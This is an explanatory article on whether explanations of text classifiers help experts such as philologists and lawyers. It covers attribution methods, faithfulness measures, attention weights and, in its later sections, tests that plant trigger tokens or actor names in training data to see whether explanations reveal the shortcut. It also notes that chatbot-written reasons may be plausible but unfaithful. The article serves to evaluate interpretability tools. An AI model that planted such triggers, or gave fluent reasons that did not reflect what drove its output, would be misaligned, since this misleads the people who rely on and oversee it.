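# Do explanations of text classifiers help domain experts? Evidence from the humanities and law

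## What it would mean for an explanation to help an expert

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "by Dante" and "not by Dante". A learning algorithm derives the sorting rule from texts whose classes are already known. Researchers have built such classifiers for domain experts, such as philologists, historians and lawyers, who are trained in the subject of the texts but usually not in machine learning. The rule is often too complicated for anyone to read, so some classifiers come with an explanation, which is further output meant to show why a text was assigned to its class. Two cases illustrate what an expert might want from an explanation.

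A Latin letter to the emperor Henry VII is signed by Cangrande della Scala, the lord of Verona, but one scholar conjectured from its contents that Dante Alighieri wrote it. *MedLatinEpi and MedLatinLit* (2020), a paper on two collections of medieval Latin texts, reports that a "Dante or not Dante" classifier labelled the letter "not Dante" with a probability of 0.974. In earlier tests the classifier had sorted 99% of texts correctly, though it scored 0.857 out of 1 on F1, a measure that gives no credit for correctly rejecting letters by other writers. The result counts against the conjecture, but it gives a philologist who finds the conjecture persuasive no argument to answer.

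In the other case, which is invented, a lawyer is deciding whether to take a client's complaint to the European Court of Human Rights. She pastes the facts into a classifier trained on the Court's past decisions, and it outputs "violation". This task, called legal outcome prediction, is to classify a case by the decision a court reached, using a text of its facts. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to detect violations in the Court's cases. The lawyer wants to know which facts affected the output, partly because she will have to argue from them.

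Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* that an authorship classifier is almost useless to scholars without an explanation. They did not survey scholars to test this, but it is easy to see why someone who has spent years on a text would not defer to a percentage alone.

### Features and explanations

A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of the text, such as words or sequences of three letters. Authorship identification, the task of identifying who wrote a text from its style, relies on very small features because writers are unlikely to control them consciously. One of the classifiers that Setzu and colleagues trained on medieval Latin used 1,000 sequences of two or three characters as its only features.

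A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why an epistle was classified as "not Dante". A global explanation covers the classifier's general behaviour, such as which letter sequences usually make it more likely to attribute a text to Dante.

Feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. Highlighting shows these scores as colours on the text. A rationale is a short passage of the input given as the reason for the prediction. A counterfactual explanation shows a similar text with a different outcome. An edited counterfactual is the input text with a small edit that changes the prediction, while a retrieved counterfactual is a real document that is similar to the input in the classifier's terms but belongs to another class.

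### Five things called help

Papers in this field often report that an explanation "helped". The word covers at least five outcomes.

An explanation may help an expert understand the classifier better, so that she can guess its output on a new text. She may trust the classifier more, which researchers usually measure by asking her. She may work faster, and more of her final answers may be correct. She may also form a new hypothesis about the texts, for example if the classifier reveals a habit of spelling or syntax that nobody had thought to count. Setzu and colleagues give finding new hypotheses as one of their two reasons for wanting explanations. The other is to check that the classifier responds to style rather than topic.

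*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example of a new hypothesis. A classifier for fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. People who invent a stay tend to leave out specifics such as the street or neighbourhood, and a reader who works that out has learned something about lying, even though the classifier's use of "Chicago" looks like a fluke of a dataset whose fakes were all about Chicago hotels.

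An explanation can improve an expert's understanding, trust and speed while making her less accurate. Suppose that a philologist sorts 100 letters as "by Petrarch" or "not", and that an archive later settles every case. The classifier alone gets 80 right, and the philologist alone gets 74. When she sees the classifier's predictions without explanations, she accepts 70 of the 80 correct ones and overrules 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 82 right. Suppose the classifier then also highlights words to explain its predictions. The highlighted words look sensible to her, so she reads less of each letter and finishes in half the time. She reports more trust in the classifier and becomes good at guessing what it will predict. But she now accepts 76 of the 80 correct predictions and overrules only 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 80 right, two fewer than without the highlighting.

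The numbers are made up, but experiments have produced the same pattern. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula's workings, while others saw only its estimates, which were the same for both groups. People who saw the workings of a formula with just two inputs were the best at predicting its estimates. Yet in the first experiment, people who saw the workings were worse at correcting the formula on odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, where its estimates were far too high. The likely cause is information overload, because the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out the odd apartments.

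People can also trust one kind of explanation more but make more accurate decisions with another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, had people judge the fat content of meals from photographs, with recommendations from a simulated AI. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four plates that it treated as similar. People preferred and trusted the list of ingredients, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the plates. For example, if the photograph showed churros and the "similar" plates were all sweet potato fries, they could see that the AI had made a mistake. Neither experiment used texts or experts, so we can't infer from them how a philologist would behave. But they do show that we shouldn't treat a high trust rating, or a good understanding of the classifier, as evidence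 of better decisions. For text classifiers, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, found that users rated global explanations as more satisfying and trustworthy than local ones, but less practical.

### The argument in five premises

Accuracy matters most when a court case or an attribution depends on the answer. The argument for expecting explanations to improve it is roughly as follows.

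1. The explanation reports what actually moved the classifier.
2. The expert can understand the explanation.
3. The expert can compare the reported grounds with the grounds that her field accepts.
4. The explanation looks different when the prediction is wrong.
5. The expert acts on that difference, at an acceptable cost.

Therefore, experts decide better with the explanation than with the bare prediction.

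It is worth seeing first why an argument is necessary at all. One might think that more information can only help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that for an ideal reader an explanation adds nothing. Write $X$ for the text, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $Z$ for the explanation, and let $R$ be the best average result that a perfectly rational reader could achieve with a given set of these. Then

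$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

The reason is that a program computes $Z$ from $X$ and $\hat{Y}$, so any evidence in $Z$ about the right answer was already in $X$ and $\hat{Y}$. Highlighting a letter, for example, creates no new evidence about who wrote it. But real readers, unlike ideal ones, overlook things and cannot count a thousand character sequences in their heads. An explanation can help them only by making the existing evidence easier to use, and the five premises describe one way this could happen.

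#### What moved the classifier

The property in premise 1 is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what influenced the classifier's prediction. Plausibility is the degree to which it matches the reasons an expert would give. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she believes gives the program's real reasons. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they argue, she may be in the worst position of all, because she approves of reasons that played no part in the prediction.

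An explanation can, however, improve decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them that the prediction was wrong, but the highlights would not show how the classifier made its predictions. Better decisions alone therefore do not prove that an explanation was faithful, and premise 1 is necessary for this particular argument because the expert in it judges the classifier's grounds.

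The distinction matters more now that many texts are classified by large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models can write out reasons in fluent prose, whereas most studies with experts used older classifiers that cannot. (Namazov and colleagues used LEGAL-BERT, an earlier type of language model.) Fluent reasons are very likely to be plausible. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that making them more plausible has made them less faithful, perhaps because developers train the models on human approval. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found, however, a positive correlation between the two properties, though in a small sample and with another language model grading plausibility. Tests of faithfulness rest on differing assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists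 the matter as an open problem. Findings from older classifiers therefore do not automatically apply to large language models. Written reasons are easier to understand than scores for letter sequences, which favours premise 2, but premise 1 is harder to establish for them.

#### What the expert can make of it

Premise 2 is less trivial than it sounds. Setzu and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell whether two Latin texts share an author, and the feature with the largest weight was the letter pair "ae". A philologist can read that, but it is unclear what she should conclude from it. Such predictions also combine small contributions from many features, so a list short enough to read leaves out most of what produced the prediction.

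An expert who understands an explanation still has to judge whether the classifier's grounds are good, and for that she needs knowledge that the explanation does not contain. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. Highlighting shows the alien that "basketball" pushes an article towards "sports". It can now predict the classifier better, but it cannot tell when "sports" is the wrong answer. More generally, they prove that once people have seen the prediction, an explanation derived only from the classifier cannot improve their grasp of the right answer, or of the classifier's errors, unless they bring some knowledge of the task. An expert can use that knowledge to check relevance (whether a feature should count at all) and mechanism (whether it should count in this direction).

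This is a reason to expect more from experts than from the lay people in most experiments. A human rights lawyer knows which facts bear on a fair trial. The philologist's position is more awkward because, as Setzu and colleagues describe it, she asks whether a candidate author could have known the events in the letter and whether its opinions fit his, while the classifier counts small features of style. The two approaches complement each other, which makes the classifier worth having. But it also means that the grounds her field accepts may hardly overlap with those the explanation shows, leaving her little to compare.

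#### Wrong predictions that look wrong

Premise 4 is the one I expect a hopeful reader to skip over, if only because it is natural to assume that bad predictions are made for bad reasons.

The invented Petrarch classifier makes 80 right and 20 wrong predictions. If a quarter of the explanations in each group look odd, a philologist who overrules every odd-looking case corrects 5 errors but discards 20 correct answers, so she ends with 65 right, compared with 80 for the classifier alone. If instead the explanation looks odd in 15 of the 20 wrong cases and only 4 of the 80 right ones, the same policy gives her 91. Faithful explanations could produce either result, because a classifier can be right on grounds that no scholar would accept and wrong on grounds that look respectable.

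#### Acting on the difference

Even a telling difference doesn't help an expert who never looks at it. Overreliance means accepting the classifier's prediction when it is wrong; in the Petrarch example, it rose from 8 to 16 of the 20 wrong predictions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of going along. In five studies with 731 participants, a simulated AI proposed the way out of a maze. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer paid more.

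The same reasoning raises a concern about legal texts, though they are very different from mazes. If a lawyer has to reread the whole statement of facts to judge whether a highlighted passage matters, the explanation saves her almost no work. But the answer matters far more to her than to someone paid to solve mazes, which should make her more willing to check.

### Checking the grounds or checking the answer

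Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only insofar as it lets a person verify the answer. They consider faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the classifier's grounds, largely irrelevant to decisions. Anyone can check a path drawn through a maze by tracing it, however the program found it, but highlighted words in a review usually don't let a reader verify the classifier's answer.

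The objection is stronger for the philologist than for the lawyer. Nobody can confirm from highlighted character sequences that Dante did not write a particular letter. But a lawyer might come close to checking the answer herself if the rationale highlights, say, four years of detention without a hearing, because that fact is itself a legal ground.

Their standard of success is also stricter than the conclusion of the five-premise argument. They ask for complementary performance, where person and classifier together do better than either does alone. The Petrarch philologist achieved this with bare predictions (82, against 74 and 80) but not after highlighting was added. Fok and Weld list 29 pairings of a task with a type of explanation from earlier studies. Only five clearly showed complementary performance, and those were the five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed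 verification. None of the five used highlighting on a text classifier. This match calls for some caution because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That average covers many kinds of task and includes systems without explanations. A later re-analysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found an association between explanations and better joint performance when participants learned afterwards whether they had been right, and worse performance when they did not. This correlation across studies is tentative, but it fits premise 4, that people have to find out what a wrong prediction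 looks like before they can spot one. A lawyer eventually sees how the Court rules, but a philologist studying a disputed medieval letter may never learn whether a prediction about it was right.

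## Feature attribution: which words moved the classifier

A linear classifier is the one kind whose attribution scores nobody has to estimate. It stores a weight for each feature, adds up the weights of the features that occur in the text, and converts the total into a probability:

$$z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the text contains feature $i$ and 0 if it does not, $w_i$ is the classifier's learned weight for that feature, and $b$ is a constant. The feature's score is $w_i x_i$. Premise 1, that the explanation shows what actually moved the classifier, holds automatically here because the classifier's calculation consists only of these scores and the constant.

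Most current text classifiers are neural networks, in which each word's effect depends on the other words. For example, a hypothetical classifier might read very short verdicts and output the probability of "convicted".

| Text | Probability of "convicted" |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.50 |
| "guilty" | 0.80 |
| "not guilty" | 0.20 |

A linear classifier with one weight per word cannot produce these four numbers. "Not" changes nothing by itself, so its weight would have to be zero, and "not guilty" would then get the same 0.80 as "guilty". This classifier responds to the two words together, so any method that gives each word its own score has to divide their joint effect between them, and different methods divide it differently.

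### Deletion and Shapley values

The simplest method is leave-one-out deletion: strike out one word and see how much the output changes. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, write the score of word $i$ as

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}),$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for the full text and $f(x_{-i})$ the output without that word. Deleting "not" from "not guilty" leaves "guilty", so "not" scores $0.20 - 0.80 = -0.60$. Deleting "guilty" leaves "not", so "guilty" scores $0.20 - 0.50 = -0.30$.

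SHAP is a set of techniques for estimating Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. There they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a text, the players are the words and the payoff is the difference between the output for the full text and the output for an empty one. Add the words one at a time, note how much each changes the output when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival:

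$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $S$ is any group of those words without word $i$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

Two words can be added in only two orders. Adding "not" first leaves the output unchanged, and adding "guilty" next lowers it by 0.30. Adding "guilty" first raises the output by 0.30, and adding "not" next lowers it by 0.60. The average change is −0.30 for "not" and 0 for "guilty".

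Deletion gives "not" a score of −0.60 and "guilty" a score of −0.30, while Shapley values give them −0.30 and 0. Both results are correct, but the methods treat the combination of the two words differently. "Not" alone contributes 0 to the classifier's output, "guilty" alone contributes +0.30, and the combination contributes a further −0.60. Shapley values split the −0.60 equally between the two words. Deletion assigns all of it to each word, because removing either one destroys the combination. The deletion scores therefore add up to −0.90, although the output for "not guilty" is only 0.30 below the output for an empty text. The Shapley scores add up to exactly −0.30.

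The word "guilty" has a strong effect whether it is added before or after "not", but the two effects, +0.30 and −0.30, average to a Shapley score of zero. A lawyer who saw the scores as highlighting would find "not" coloured and "guilty" blank. She would probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier had ignored "guilty" and would make the same prediction without it, when removing the word actually moves the output from 0.20 to 0.50. She might also wrongly conclude that "not" counts against conviction by itself.

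Deletion scores can also mislead. A score of −0.30 for "guilty" means that the word lowers the probability of conviction in a text that already contains "not". A lawyer could reasonably misread it as showing that the classifier treats "guilty" on its own as a sign of innocence, and might decide that the program was broken. Experts can avoid these errors if they know what each method measures, but colouring the words doesn't give them that information.

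### LIME and gradients

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for real texts because even a 30-word sentence has over a billion subsets of words, so SHAP estimates them from a sample of subsets. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also uses a sample. It makes copies of the text with random words removed, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the formula.

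"Not guilty" has only four possible copies, counting the original, so the formula can be fitted by hand. If all four count equally, the best formula starts at 0.65, subtracts 0.30 for "not" and adds nothing for "guilty". These scores are the same as the Shapley scores. The formula is wrong by 0.15 on each of the four texts, which can't be seen from the highlighting. If each missing word halves a copy's weight, the scores become −0.40 and −0.10. The more weight close copies get, the nearer the scores come to those from deletion. Whether "guilty" is highlighted therefore depends partly on the weighting, a setting the lawyer has never heard of.

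Other methods use calculations from inside the neural network. The network turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes as those numbers change slightly. Some methods use the gradient's overall size as the word's score, which discards the direction of the effect. Others multiply the gradient by the word's numbers, a method called gradient times input. Both can be affected by saturation. Once the classifier's probability for a label is close to 100%, small changes hardly affect it, so the gradient may be close to zero even for the word that raised the probability that high.

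Integrated gradients is meant to cure this. It starts from a baseline $b$ that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\bigl(b + t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over, say, 100 steps. To apply this to the example, suppose that the classifier could read a word at partial strength, with $a$ for the strength of "not" and $g$ for the strength of "guilty", each between 0 and 1. The simplest function that fits all four probabilities is

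$$f(a,g) = 0.50 + 0.30g - 0.60ag.$$

At the full text, where both strengths are 1, the gradients are −0.60 for "not" and −0.30 for "guilty", the same as the deletion scores. Along the path from the empty text to the full text, both strengths equal $t$, so the gradients are $-0.60t$ and $0.30 - 0.60t$. Their averages are −0.30 and 0, the same as the Shapley scores. Real networks don't blend words this simply, and the methods can then give completely different scores.

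| Method | "not" | "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Gradient times input | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| LIME, each missing word halves the weight | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| LIME, equal weights | −0.30 | 0 |
| Shapley values | −0.30 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from the empty text | −0.30 | 0 |

The choice of baseline affects which features get credit, and Zhuo and Ge (2024) report in *IG²* that there is no consensus on which baseline is best. Their clearest example is a photograph of a Doberman. With an all-black image as the baseline, the dog's black coat gets no credit because it matches, and the white background gets credit instead. For text, the candidates include a vector of zeros and the placeholder that a language model uses for a hidden word, and it is hard to say which of these carries no information for a given classifier.

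Attribution methods can also disagree on real texts, not just toy examples. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) compare four methods' explanations of the same classifier's prediction for a film review. The size of the gradient gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling score.

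### From scores to a rationale

Lawyers don't argue from single words, so some systems turn the scores into passages. The simplest rule keeps the $k$ words with the highest scores. Namazov and colleagues adapted a procedure called ISR to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It takes every run of adjacent tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes) of a given length, from five tokens up to 2.5% of the text, and adds up the scores in each run. It merges overlapping runs and keeps those that score above the average for their length. It repeats this for several lengths and attribution methods, then selects the combination whose removal changes the prediction most.

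The other procedure they tested, MaRC, selects passages directly rather than from scores. It searches for a set of passages such that the prediction holds when everything else is masked but not when the passages themselves are masked. Its objective also rewards short selections and unbroken passages.

A high score does not guarantee a good rationale. "Not" has the largest score in every row of the table above, so a one-word rationale for "not guilty" would be "not". But the classifier's output for "not" alone is 0.50, the same as for an empty text.

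### Measuring faithfulness by removal

Nobody can look up the true reasons of a neural network, so researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly. If a rationale is what moved the classifier, the rationale alone should produce about the same prediction (sufficiency), and the text without it should not (comprehensiveness). Namazov and colleagues use the following definitions, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $R$ the rationale and $x_{\setminus R}$ the text with the rationale removed:

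$$\text{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid R)\bigr)$$

$$\text{Comp}(R) = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x_{\setminus R})\bigr)$$

These raw values are hard to compare between texts, since a classifier that says "violation" to everything would appear to have sufficient rationales everywhere. The normalised versions therefore use a text with every word masked as a zero point, and $\text{Suff}(0)$ is its sufficiency:

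$$\text{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{\text{Suff}(R) - \text{Suff}(0)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(R) = \frac{\text{Comp}(R)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)}.$$

Suppose that a classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.90 on the full facts, 0.85 on the rationale alone, 0.60 on the facts without the rationale, and 0.50 on a fully masked text. Sufficiency is $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$, and the masked text scores $1 - 0.40 = 0.60$. Normalised sufficiency is therefore $(0.95 - 0.60)/0.40 = 0.875$. Comprehensiveness is $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$, and the normalised value is $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$. In words, the rationale alone recovers seven eighths of what the full text adds to a blank one, and removing it loses three quarters. (Many papers define sufficiency as the drop itself, so that lower is better. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) is one.)

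The two measures can disagree. For "not guilty", the classifier predicts "not convicted" with a probability of 0.80. The rationale "not" has a normalised sufficiency of 0 because, on its own, it gives that class no higher a probability than a blank text does. Removing "not" lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, which gives a normalised comprehensiveness of $0.60/0.30 = 2$. The value can exceed 1 because removing a word can lower the probability of the predicted class below what a blank text gives.

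On the Court's cases, Namazov and colleagues found that most attribution methods barely beat chance. Randomly assigned scores gave a normalised sufficiency of 0.25 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.45, compared with 0.26 and 0.43 for integrated gradients, 0.31 and 0.46 for LIME, and 0.28 and 0.62 for ISR. MaRC scored much higher, at 0.61 and 0.78, but it searches for the very properties the test measures. Legal experts were still mostly unconvinced by its rationales, as a later section describes.

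A figure like 0.61 also has no agreed meaning. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) points out that researchers use sufficiency to rank methods, but that it is unclear what counts as a high or low score in absolute terms. The ranking can also change with the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, one of which checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Shapley values pass this test by definition, as they did for "not guilty". Deletion fails it, even though its scores accurately reported the effect of deleting words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also starts by observing that the usual criteria for attributions and for rationales disagree.

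### Texts with words missing

A more basic objection is that these tests use texts unlike any the classifier was trained on. It was trained on whole sentences, so if its output drops when most of the words in a statement of facts are masked, the cause may be that the rationale mattered or that the text no longer makes sense. The objection also applies to explanation methods such as deletion, SHAP and LIME, which all depend on the classifier's outputs for texts with words removed or masked.

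The problem gets worse as more words are missing. Pham and colleagues measured this on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a paragraph. Deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 3.5, 4.9 and 1.1 percentage points, respectively. On LIME's copies, which lack half their words on average, accuracy fell by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points.

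One remedy is to replace a word with something natural instead of leaving a gap. Input marginalisation does this with BERT, a language model that can fill in a hidden word. It tries BERT's suggestions, weights the classifier's output for each by how likely BERT considers it, and compares the average with the original output. The paper that introduced the method reported that it beat deletion. *Double Trouble* argues that it doesn't, mainly because BERT's suggestion can be the word that was already there. Suppose that in the verdict example BERT, shown "not" followed by a gap, suggests "guilty" with a probability of 0.98. If the other suggestions leave the output at 0.50, the average is $0.98 \times 0.20 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.206$. The original output was 0.20, so "guilty" gets a score of about −0.006. (The real method compares log-odds, but the effect is the same.) The score is near zero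 because the word was easy to guess, even though replacing it with a different word would move the output from 0.20 to 0.50.

Input marginalisation scores a word by replacing it with BERT's guesses, so it can understate the importance of words that are easy to guess. This would be a serious flaw for experts in law and the humanities, whose texts are full of such words. Pham and colleagues found that BERT guessed the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the task. They also scrambled the last layer of a film-review classifier, which should disrupt any faithful explanation. Deletion scores changed sign 71% of the time, compared with only 62% for input marginalisation.

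Pham and colleagues also found that the earlier evaluation had favoured input marginalisation because it tested explanations by replacing important words with BERT's suggestions, which is how the method itself works. On film reviews, input marginalisation came first under that test but last under one that deleted the words, where plain deletion came first. They say that sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same bias in principle, since a test that masks words gives an advantage to methods that mask words.

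One way round the bias is to remove the highest-scoring words from every text and train a new classifier on what is left. If the explanations found the important words, the new classifier should do badly. On film reviews, removing the 10% of words that scored highest under deletion cut accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6%. Using input marginalisation's scores instead cut it to 76.2%, and removing random words cut it to 89.2%. When more words were removed, deletion and input marginalisation did not differ significantly. Replacement did help LIME slightly but consistently, which makes sense because LIME's copies are so badly damaged. But retraining examines a different classifier from the one the expert is using. If two words carry the same information, the old classifier may have relied on one of them and the new one can use the other, so a correct explanation would look wrong.

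Cesarini and colleagues reported much higher faithfulness for explanations of a film review classifier. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the summed scores of a set of words and the change in output when they altered that set. With 1,000 words as features, LIME reached 0.91, SHAP 0.78, and a third method, quantitative input influence, 0.95. With 10,000 words, LIME reached 0.92, while SHAP needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory and the third method took too long to finish. Even with 1,000 words, SHAP took 40 seconds per explanation, compared with about one second for LIME.

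The classifier was linear, which makes these numbers less reassuring. Its weights could be read directly, and it didn't capture interactions between words, such as "not" and "guilty". LIME also fits a linear formula, so this was close to the easiest possible test for it. With only 10 features, LIME's correlation was −0.02 and that of random scores was −0.82, which suggests that the measure is unreliable when there are few features to average over.

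In the same study, 27 of 39 users trusted a global explanation (a general list of words) more than local ones, and only two chose LIME's. The 27 had no way to see which explanation was faithful. Their comments suggest that they looked for words that made sense in a review, so their preference is evidence about plausibility. They were also lay people who hardly needed help with the task.

### The dispute over attention weights

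Attention weights seem to avoid the problem of missing words. BERT and the models behind chatbots are transformers, networks that process a text in layers. In each layer, units called attention heads give every word a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and use these weights to mix the words' content into a new list of numbers. In a classifier, one position gathers the information for the final label, and its weights on the words look like ready-made scores. If a head put 0.7 on "not" and 0.3 on "guilty", the explanation would colour "not" more strongly.

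The argument for using attention weights as explanations is that they are part of the computation, so nobody has to delete words or choose a baseline to get them. But a weight measures only how much of a word's content an attention head took in, not what that content was or what the network did with it afterwards. Because weights are never negative, they can't distinguish a word that counts towards "convicted" from one that counts against it. And if two words carry the same content, only the sum of their weights affects the result, so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would produce the same prediction as 0.3 and 0.7, with quite different highlighting. Defenders can fairly reply that the weights aren't fictitious, because the network used this set even if another would have given the same prediction. But that doesn't justify reading the darker word as the more important one.

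Measurements of how well attention explains a classifier also disagree. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses LIME and a version of SHAP to explain large language models because earlier work found their explanations more comprehensive than attention-based ones. On the Court's cases, attention scored 0.26 for normalised sufficiency and 0.42 for normalised comprehensiveness, no better than random scores. But when Namazov and colleagues tested only whether the classifier still chose the right label from the rationale, attention was the best of all the methods, with an F1 of 0.73 against 0.77 for the full text. It also came first when they removed the top-scoring words and retrained. They attribute the conflict to a difference between the tests, since one kind uses the classifier's confidence and the other uses only its labels. A lawyer who wants to know which passages would sustain the prediction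 might reasonably care more about the second kind.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, come closer to settling what attention does. They trained GPT-2, an early and small relative of today's chatbots, to classify film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names occurred in 0.3% of the training reviews, but inserting the name from the negative reviews into positive ones still cut accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. A few attention heads in the later layers concentrated on the names and pushed the output towards a label. When the researchers switched these heads off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30.

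Attention can be a real part of the mechanism, but Eshuijs and colleagues warn that attention weights alone can mislead. Their own method, head-based token attribution, multiplies each weight by a measure of how far the content at that word favours one label over the other, then adds up the results over the influential heads. Unlike raw weights, the total shows which label a word favours. They acknowledge that the method could highlight a full stop, because by the later layers the full stop may have accumulated the meaning of the sentence before it.

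### Planted shortcuts

Eshuijs and colleagues could judge explanations because they knew what the classifier had learned. Bastings and colleagues had turned this idea into a general test some years earlier. They took three collections of English texts (short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not) and added examples in which made-up tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, the label depended on a single token. In the others, one token counted only if a second was present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens.

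Next they checked that the classifiers had learned to use the planted tokens. On test texts where only those tokens predicted the label, the classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%. So the planted tokens must have moved the predictions, and a faithful method should rank them highest. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were planted tokens, as a range over the three collections. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text in sequence.

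| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

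No method was best in every setting. Gradient times input was perfect at finding a single token in the LSTM but poor on BERT, and the size of the gradient showed nearly the reverse pattern. Small changes in a method's settings also mattered. For BERT on short reviews with one planted token, integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the placeholder as its baseline and 0.29 with a vector of zeros. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but many of these differences are very large.

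For a BERT-family classifier, such as the one used on the Court's cases, the size of the gradient looks like the best choice, but it doesn't show whether a word pushed the classifier toward or away from a label. For "not guilty", a lawyer would learn that both words matter but not which way each one pushed.

The later test used a different network and subtler shortcuts, which were real actors' names planted in a small fraction of reviews. LIME and head-based token attribution both separated the planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. Head-based attribution also did better than LIME when no one knew in advance how high a score should count as suspicious, and it needed one pass through the network where LIME needed 3,000. However, it was the researchers' own method, and they tried it only on names.

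Shortcuts may be harder to detect in text than in images. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted shortcuts in classifiers that read an image and a text together, then flagged predictions that relied unusually heavily on one or the other. This caught every planted image shortcut but only 73.8% of the planted text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts but raised false alarms on 4% to 7% of normal inputs. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) instead tested attribution methods on data in which neither particular words nor their positions should have signalled a class, and found that the methods still favoured certain words and positions. A philologist who notices that the highlighting often falls on the opening words of a letter would need to rule out such a bias before concluding anything about the author.

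Planted shortcuts are an easy test because a single cause, contained in one or two words, completely determines the label. A prediction about a fair trial or a disputed letter more likely depends on hundreds of weak signals, many of which interact, and Bastings and colleagues themselves caution that word scores reveal neither the interactions nor the classifier's logic. Premise 1 is therefore reasonably well supported for linear classifiers and for crude shortcuts in some neural ones, but largely unproven for the predictions that experts most want explained.

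A philologist could use this test on her own classifier. She could ask the people who built it to insert a nonsense word into some of the letters by Dante, retrain the classifier, and check whether the highlighting marks that word. If it doesn't, she has little reason to trust the same highlighting on Dante's prose.

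## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the prediction

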